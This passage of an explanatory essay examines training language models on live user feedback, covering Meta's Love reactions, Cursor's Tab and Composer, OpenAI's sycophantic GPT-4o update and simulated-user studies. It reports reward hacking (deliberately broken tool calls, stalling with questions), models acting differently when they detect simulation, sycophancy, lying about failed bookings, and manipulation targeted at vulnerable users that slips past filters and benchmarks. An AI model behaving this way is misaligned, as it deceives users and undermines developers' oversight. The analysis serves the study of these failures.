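Meta later trained a language model's weights on reactions from a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the Love reaction, an emoji that people can attach to a reply. The signal is easy to collect but sparse, and a missing reaction means very little.

Han and colleagues dealt with the sparseness by training a reward model, P[Love], to predict how likely a reply was to receive a Love reaction. P[Love] can score any reply, including the many that received no reaction. Meta used it to forecast how users would respond to a new model before release, and also as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live comparison, Love reactions rose by 28%.

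That is good evidence that user reactions in production can change a model's behaviour at scale, but weaker evidence that the answers improved, because Meta had trained the model to produce the outcome that rose. Han and colleagues report that optimising for Love reactions led to reward hacking, and that they had to balance that objective carefully against the other two.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

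Programmers react to code suggestions in a more practical way, by using them or not. Cursor began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it in the editor, where the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Sometimes no model could know what the programmer is about to do, and then the best suggestion is none. GitHub's Copilot apparently handled this in 2022 with a separate filter, a simple statistical model that scored each situation on 11 features and suppressed the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing. In the simplified version that Jain presents, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward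 for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance earns -0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward in the actual product also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

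Cursor updates the weights with a policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s,θ) · R(s,a) ]

In this formula, s is the state of the user's code, a is the action the model takes, θ stands for the weights, and J is the average reward. ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes action a more probable, and the reward R multiplies it. E averages over actions chosen by the current policy, so the formula is exact only for on-policy data. To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and watch what users do with it, which took one and a half to two hours per step for Tab.

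The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed nearly the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and users had accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Tab therefore seems mainly to have learned when to show nothing. This spares programmers many interruptions, but it is a narrower improvement than learning to write better code.

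### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's larger model, is an agent that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains the model on live use.

1. **Serve.** The current checkpoint answers requests from users who have chosen Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
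2. **Collect.** The editor records how users respond, across billions of tokens of interaction.
3. **Score.** A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
4. **Update.** The training system calculates a change to all the model's weights.
5. **Test.** The new checkpoint goes through a set of automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
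6. **Deploy.** If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the next cycle begins.

Federico Cassano, who led Cursor's research on Composer 2, would not describe the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He did say that the live loop checks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output.

Live training is attractive because it includes the user. Cursor can closely simulate a programmer's computer but not the programmer, and using a model to simulate the programmer introduces errors. According to Cassano, models can also sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and behave differently.

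Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for the short cycle. Training on older data is harder, and it makes the model more likely to overdo a change. Suppose users dislike how many comments a checkpoint adds to their code, and one update reduces the comments to a sensible number. If the next update still uses the old logs, which contain the same complaints, it will reduce the comments again, although the current model no longer has the fault. Fresh logs would show that users were now satisfied.

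Large batches are necessary because individual reactions are noisy. A user may complain because the code was wrong, because the request was vague or because they were having a bad day. If individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average over n sessions has a typical error of 1/√n. An improvement of 0.01 would be undetectable with 100 sessions, where the error is 0.1, but easy to detect with a million, where the error is 0.001.

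Live training also cannot use the group comparison common in reinforcement learning for language models. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and reward the better attempts. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so a low score may mean a bad answer or just a hard task.

Cassano says the method is still inefficient, partly because many processors stand idle while each update waits for users to react to the latest checkpoint. In Composer 2's simulated training, a step took five to fifteen minutes, so 20 to 60 steps would fit into one five-hour live cycle.

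Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, which it had released in February. It reported these changes from live A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the outcomes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the first change is relative, as is usual, and 60% of edits had survived before, then about 61.4% survived afterwards. Edit survival is a fairly good measure, because programmers have practical reasons to delete bad code. The fall in complaints is harder to interpret, since users may complain less because the answers are better or just because they arrive sooner. Because the reward is secret, nobody outside Cursor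 can tell how independent these measures are of what the model was trained to increase.

Most of Composer's ability comes from training that doesn't involve live users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main phases: further training on a large body of code, then reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor built it on. Cassano explained that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the infrastructure, called live training the cherry on top.

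### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer acts by sending the editor short structured instructions called tool calls, such as one to open a file. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make what Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberately broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Invented numbers show why training favoured broken calls. Suppose that success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no penalty because the example is removed from training. Removing the example does not directly encourage broken calls. But every penalty for a failed attempt makes honest attempts less likely, so other responses become more likely. Over many updates, the probability can shift to broken calls, the one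 response that Cursor never penalised. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures. In this example they would now score −1, so an honest attempt would be the better choice.

The other hack looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it did not write could not lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring questions over risky edits, however rare edits became. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

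Tab's reward has a similar asymmetry, since showing nothing earns zero and a bad suggestion earns a negative reward. Cursor wants this for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. In an agent, the same incentive can be a loophole, because a user who asks for a bug fix and gets a question back has lost time.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. The model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores reactions. But they write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users have work to finish and will object, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score.

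Cursor's own cases support this only in part. Users who received broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but the rule that discarded those examples kept their annoyance out of the reward. In both cases engineers had to change how the system collected or scored examples, and more feedback under the old rules would have made things worse. Simulations also don't hide all cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and used a leftover cache file to work out what the missing function had looked like. In another case it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it needed. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, without user feedback.

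Real use provides measurements outside the reward, such as whether a team keeps the code or whether people continue to use the product. These may reveal that a model is gaming its reward, but only when the resulting faults are ones users can notice. A programmer will notice a missing edit within seconds, whereas a security hole may stay hidden for years, and the code that contains it counts as a success until someone finds it.

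### After SpaceX bought Cursor

It is not publicly known whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cassano described it in the present tense in spring 2026, and said Cursor was trying to shorten the interval but would later have to lengthen it. Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone for half a day can't be judged until it has finished. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will assess a complete result.

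SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 and, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), has since merged the two companies' product and model teams. The announcements of newer models do not mention live training. Composer 2.5 learned partly from short hints placed where it had gone wrong, a form of self-distillation similar to learning from hindsight. Cursor wrote the hints to target specific faults and does not describe them as users' messages. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists training on filtered, model-generated examples and on a wide range of agentic tasks.

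The product was also renamed Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported, and its website had already begun to list Grok rather than Composer among its models. There is no public evidence that the newer Grok models learn from users every few hours, but the loop may still be running. Composer 2's technical report does not mention the loop either, although Cassano confirmed that it was running at the time.

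### Lost skills and missed faults

A language model uses the same weights for many skills, so an update that improves one can damage another. Severe loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. A product that retrains on its users is at risk because the model trains only on what people are currently asking for. If few users write in an old programming language this month, training does almost nothing to preserve the model's skill in it.

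Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proposed one remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, their method minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θ\*ᵢ is the value that weight i had after task A, and Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight. Weights that matter a lot to task A become hard to change, while the others stay free to change. λ sets how much task A counts. This is difficult to apply to a chat assistant because its "task A" includes everything anyone might ask.

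Developers more often restrict changes in the model's outputs. Composer 2's simulated training includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities, so an output that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Training calculates this average only from outputs on the training tasks, so abilities those tasks don't use can deteriorate without adding to the penalty.

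Fresh data probably helps here too. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared on-policy reinforcement learning with training on fixed example answers. At similar performance on a new task, the on-policy models kept more of their earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this happens because on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the model's existing behaviour.

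Cursor also has less reason than most companies to worry about its model losing unrelated skills as it retrains. Cassano describes a model's weights as a storage drive with a fixed capacity, and Cursor wants to fill all of it with software engineering inside its own product. It would hardly matter to Cursor if Composer became worse at helping someone write a personal letter. A company with a general assistant would have to protect that ability while training on feedback that is mostly about other things.

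The tests between update and release are supposed to catch such losses. Cursor draws the CursorBench tasks from its own engineers' sessions, so they are closer to real work than most public benchmarks. The median task changes 181 lines and has a request of only 390 characters. Other tests cover how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that call for no editing. But a team can only write tests for faults it has thought of. During Composer 2's simulated training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor noticed this by monitoring the model and added rewards to counter it. OpenAI's tests similarly failed to stop the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic.

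When releases are frequent, regressions too small for each release's checks to catch can add up. If each new checkpoint lost 0.2% of some ability, comparing it with the previous one would probably not reveal the loss. But after a month of releases every five hours, 144 in all, the model would have lost about a quarter of that ability. Comparing each checkpoint with one from several months earlier, as well as with the previous one, would expose this drift.

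### Whose conversations can be used

Cursor's users can decide whether the company trains on their data by using a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on a user's data while the mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and use them to train its models. Cursor's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents, rules out training on users' inputs unless they have explicitly agreed, reported the material themselves, or triggered a security review. The two documents are consistent if turning Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement.

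A revision after June 2026 added SpaceXAI to the companies whose retention rules users should check, but ConductAtlas judged that data handling had not changed in practice. In October, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) noted that Cursor had removed an explicit statement from its privacy policy that it does not "sell" or "share" personal data in certain ways. The removal does not show that Cursor has started to do either.

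Users' privacy choices affect what the model learns. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, quotes the company's security page as stating that more than half of all users had Privacy Mode on. If so, live training used data from only a minority of users. Programmers with confidential code are probably more likely to turn the mode on, so the training data may underrepresent how programmers work at banks and hospitals, for example.

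Companies that run ordinary chat assistants usually train on users' conversations unless the user objects. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". By default, it does not train on data from business accounts or its API. Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it.

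Anthropic did not generally train on consumer chats until it changed its terms in August 2025. It then asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training, and the notice shown to existing users had the permission switched on by default. Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. The choice applies to new and resumed conversations on these accounts, including coding sessions. Business services have separate terms.

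A developer with permission to train on a conversation could use it as text to imitate, take only the user's question and generate new answers to it, or convert the user's reaction into a reward. Each method would affect the model differently. Neither company has published a full account of which methods it uses, on how many conversations, or how often. OpenAI has confirmed one case, in which it used a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

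Consent is also hard to take back. A user can delete a conversation or change the setting, but this does not undo weight changes the conversation has already caused. If a product retrains every few months, a user who opts out the next morning may still be in time, but with a five-hour cycle, several checkpoints may have trained on the data by then. The data also often concerns other people, who have not agreed to its use. For example, a woman who asks for help with a letter may tell the assistant why she and her brother stopped speaking.

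## When users reward the wrong answers

A developer with permission to train on users' reactions still needs to know whether users react more favourably to better answers. The woman writing to her brother might give a draft a thumbs-up and later regret sending it. A customer who can't see the company's records might thank an assistant for a refund that never went through. Some people might also rate answers dishonestly to change what the model tells everyone else.

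Collecting more ratings does little to solve these problems. Errors caused by bad moods and vague requests mostly average out in large batches because they push ratings in different directions. But a shared taste for flattery pushes ratings in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't remove the bias.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

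OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more in total when

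0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

This is true whenever w is greater than 1/3. Training still favours the honest answer at a weight of 0.3, but it favours the flattering one at 0.4. Changes that look harmless in separate tests can therefore cause trouble together. If three changes each added 0.12 to w, none would exceed the threshold alone, but together they would.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and other changes in the update may each have contributed to the shift towards sycophancy. The other changes included the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

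Before release, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and none of the standard pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

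The A/B tests, like Meta's live test of Love reactions, measured the kind of approval that training had rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the fault.

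Removing ratings from the reward would not necessarily remove sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on where it comes from. In one analysis it cites, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which of two answers people preferred. But another team found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, although a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this. Feedback may therefore strengthen a tendency that some models pick up from ordinary text.

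### What people reward in live products

Meta's experiment with Love reactions shows more directly what happens when a developer gives more weight to users' approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in this weight, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The helpfulness scores below come from a reward model, not users.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
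|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in 1,000 initially received a Love reaction, so the 28% increase raised the rate from about 0.1% to 0.128%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 19% to 37%. For the smaller increase, it is about 1% to 19%, so the benefit of the lower weight is quite uncertain.

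The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who had not finished. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

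Other changes were harder to recognise as faults. The chatbot became more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request, since users rarely give refusals a Love reaction. Han and colleagues considered the lower weight a healthy balance. But a signal that hardly depends on whether replies are true does little to train a model to tell users something unwelcome, which relationship advice may require.

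Claude's users show a similar preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, using automated tools that kept the text private. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average.

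Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who rate a draft when they receive it haven't yet had the chance to regret sending it, so a model trained on those ratings learns only from their first impression.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did afterwards. They also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case the high ratings reflect a stable preference rather than a mistake.

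People may also approve of advice that works against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers helpful. This is good evidence that ratings can fail to detect manipulation. But the researchers gave the advisers their objective, so the experiment does not show that training on ratings would produce manipulation by itself.

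### Training on exploitable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second model predicted how satisfied those users would be, and the best- and worst-rated conversations became training data. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than DPO, which needs pairs of answers to compare. Each new round used the newly trained model, and training continued until satisfaction stopped rising.

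| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion and likes agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
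| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model started out almost entirely well behaved in most settings. Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the therapy setting exploitable, meaning harmful answers could win their approval. Background notes suggested which users were easily convinced and which were independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes did not describe the exploitable users as gullible.

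The average reward explains why such a small group is enough. If a share q of users is exploitable, the model's average reward is

J = (1 − q) · J(others) + q · J(exploitable)

A model that can tell the two groups apart can raise the second term without lowering the first, so the policy with the highest reward treats the groups differently, however small q is. A smaller q slows learning because fewer conversations reward the harmful behaviour, but the same policy still has the highest reward.

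Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in standard safety-training examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it led the trained model to discourage users from booking at all instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The vetoing model was less likely to catch this. In the therapy and political settings, the vetoing model could classify the trained model's answers as harmful, but the trained model had learned to give them from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

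The most harmful models also often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference disappeared. The extra safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour from the therapy setting. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. These should detect a model that flatters everyone, but could fail to detect one that flatters only people who show certain signs of vulnerability.

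Asking the trained model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help either. In the therapy setting, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

These results come from simulated feedback, and Williams and colleagues describe the action-advice setting as unrealistic. They did not repeat the experiment with real people because doing so would have been costly and could have raised ethical problems. They argue that the results matter if a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers in this way.

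Later work qualifies these findings, though it also relies on simulated users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (weights) on versions of three of the settings, with half of the users exploitable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became towards exploitable users than towards the rest, then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size. A value of +1 would mean that the gap always grew with model size, and −1 that it always shrank.

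| Setting | Correlation between model size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer in one setting and more exploitative in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the action-advice setting gradually more like therapy. Once the prompt described the chatbot as a therapist, larger models were no longer more exploitative. When the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style, the pattern came close to that of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that a user needs care. But they are also better at detecting from tone that encouragement would please the user, and a general chat assistant will often have only tone to judge by.

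No model had to cause harm to earn a high reward. In both advice settings, for example, asking the user a question tended to raise predicted satisfaction. But it was hard to predict which models would cause harm. Three of the models showed no targeted harm when training began, and one of them later became more exploitative than two smaller models from the same family. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers examined also failed to predict the outcome. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark, which was a strong predictor only in the action-advice setting.

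The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several answers to the same prompt, so training could reinforce a harmful answer only if the model already produced it reasonably often. Safety training makes such answers rare, which provides some protection. Two models without safety training became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. Williams and colleagues instead took one answer to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated answers. If 2% of users are exploitable, only about three of the 160 conversations would involve one, but all three could be among the ten best-rated. Live training is closer to this riskier method because it also gets only one answer to each request.

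### Thanks for work that was not done

In the booking setting, even a user who was not gullible could reward a false answer, because anyone who wanted a ticket and could not see the error message would have been pleased to hear that the booking had succeeded. Cursor's argument that real users will object to a cheating model does not apply to failures that users cannot see.

Kongsilp's experiments show what can happen when a model learns from such reactions for weeks. Each night, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on those of the day's attempts that a judge had selected. The study included 127 runs, which it calls "lives", each lasting up to a year.

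One set of lives used τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark judges success by the final state of the company's database, but the simulated customer sees only the conversation. Each night the model trained on conversations that a separate, frozen model had judged successful from the customer's closing words. The frozen model generally interpreted the customers correctly, since their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

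When the larger model learned from customers' reactions, the share of test tasks it completed fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Misplaced thanks did not cause all of this decline, because the share also fell, from 23% to 13%, when the model learned only from truly successful conversations. About three quarters of those conversations were airline tasks, and the model got better at these but worse at phone support. With three runs in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where models trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions finished at 2%.

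A judge can be right about most attempts and still accept mostly failures, because the result also depends on how often the model succeeds. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes the judge accepts, and b the share of failures it accepts. The proportion of failures among the lessons is then

(1 − s)b / [sa + (1 − s)b]

Suppose the judge accepts half of all successes and a tenth of all failures. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, only about 2% of the attempts it learns from are failures, but if it succeeds 15% of the time, about 53% are. Learning from those failures may lower its success rate further, which would make the next night's training data even worse. Learning from an imperfect judge is therefore riskier for weaker models, even though they have the greatest need to improve.

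Kongsilp compared judges on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the user does know whether the purchase was right. The scores below are averages out of 100 after 14 days, and the models started at about 13. The "plain" user either said directly how the purchase had turned out or stayed silent. The "realistic" user could also be vague, or polite about a failure.

| How the nightly lessons were chosen | Simulated user | Average score |
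|---|---|---|
| No nightly training | Plain | 14.2 |
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| Model's own judgement | Plain | 27.0 |
| Model's own judgement after reading the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| Frozen reader, first version | Plain | 39.7 |
| Frozen reader, second version | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Frozen reader, third version | Realistic | 45.1 |

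Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. In a longer test, models that also read the user's words had returned to their starting level after two weeks and ended the year at an average of 5.

The average for the second reader combines two very different outcomes. Two of its five lives reached 55 and 57, close to the result with true outcomes, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each of those three had learned from between one and three polite farewells that the reader had mistaken for success. In one case, the model had bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left.

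Across 97 lives of 14 days, models tended to score lower at the end when failures made up a larger share of their lessons (rank correlation −0.81, or −0.61 without the lives that used true outcomes). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed can only produce more failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a frozen reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below, while the other thirteen lives all ended above 3.

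These results come from one author, Kongsilp, who used very small models and simulated users, and who designed the WebShop user. On WebShop, the models learned little more than how to complete a purchase, and "collapse" meant that they stopped buying. A larger model with more varied skills might recover from a few bad lessons. The comparison between judges is also imperfect, because the models that learned from true outcomes did not get the second attempts and extra training pairs that the others did.

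### Ratings given in bad faith

Users who like flattery or misread a result still rate answers honestly. Others may rate answers only to change the model's behavior, which researchers call feedback poisoning. This seems unlikely to work, because users can only encourage or discourage answers the model already gives, and what it learns from a contrived conversation might not affect its answers in normal ones.

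*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that such an attack can work. A few hundred examples measurably changed a model's behaviour, even when diluted with honest feedback, and the change carried over from the contrived conversations to ordinary ones. A large majority of honest users is therefore not enough protection. It is less clear how well an attack would work against a commercial assistant, because companies do not fully explain how they select ratings for training.

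Filters like the ones Meta used for BlenderBot may catch open abuse, but a thumbs-up on a plausible false statement may look like any other rating. Williams and colleagues add that feedback could teach a model harmful behaviour that appears only with users who fit a particular profile. Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor. An attacker could create a backdoor deliberately, but the experiment in which 2% of users were exploitable produced something very similar without an attacker.

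The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft launched it on 23 March 2016 and apologised for its offensive tweets two days later (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Tay's website had said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how Tay began repeating users' offensive messages within hours of its launch and eventually produced offensive messages of its own.

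Microsoft had stress-tested Tay with a small group of users and added filters. It blamed a coordinated attack exploiting a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not say what the vulnerability was. Tay is therefore weak evidence about poisoned training. A chatbot can repeat a message without learning anything, and Tay's later tweets could have drawn on stored conversations rather than changed weights. The episode does show that people may attack a chatbot within hours of its release, in ways that a small test with cooperative users did not reveal.

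### Choosing which reactions to trust

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible response to answers that users like at first and later regret, but long-term outcomes are hard to train on. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, but that signals as distant as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies. Retention also doesn't show that users benefit, since they may return because they have become dependent on the assistant.

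Rewarding later outcomes could make manipulation worse. If the reward depends on how satisfied a user is next month, a model can earn it by giving good advice or by changing what the user believes and wants. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. Their own attempts at such training, with conversations of up to ten steps, were too unstable to show an effect. For now, it may be safer to use long-term outcomes to test a new checkpoint than to include them in its reward. The test is also more informative if the developer has not trained the model to pass it.

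Another remedy is to have a separate, frozen model interpret users' reactions, as Kongsilp did. Training cannot make this judge more lenient. But the model being trained can still exploit weaknesses the judge already has, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye because goodbyes scored well.

A reader can also abstain by discarding any reaction without a clear verdict. Kongsilp's third version does this, and it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells after failures as approval, compared with 15.8% for the second version. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the third version's labelling guide contained an example almost identical to a farewell that had misled the second. Abstaining also reduced the share of plain acceptances counted as approval from 70% to 59%. The models that used the third version learned from only about two attempts a day. These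 were the models that did well at first and then declined. Four of the five fell from between 53 and 60 after two weeks to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

Discarding most reactions is less of a problem for a company with millions of users than for a model that learns from one person. But the remaining reactions would come disproportionately from people who state their opinions bluntly, so the company would still have to check whether those people's preferences were typical.

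Users can only report what they know, so Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only when the user could check the result, and otherwise combining it with evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. An airline's database can confirm that a booking exists, and a later product return or cancelled order can reveal a failure. A letter to an estranged brother has no such record, so expert readers may have to judge it instead. OpenAI now says it will let concerns of this kind block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

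## Models that grade their own answers

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so a developer could have them judge only a tiny share of the letters an assistant drafts. With self-critique, the assistant could judge every draft itself, using some extra computation. It would also avoid some problems with user feedback. A user writing to her brother may be hurt or angry when she rates a draft, and a customer may thank the assistant for a refund that never arrives. But the model has the same blind spots when it judges a draft as when it wrote it.

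### From written principles to self-awarded scores

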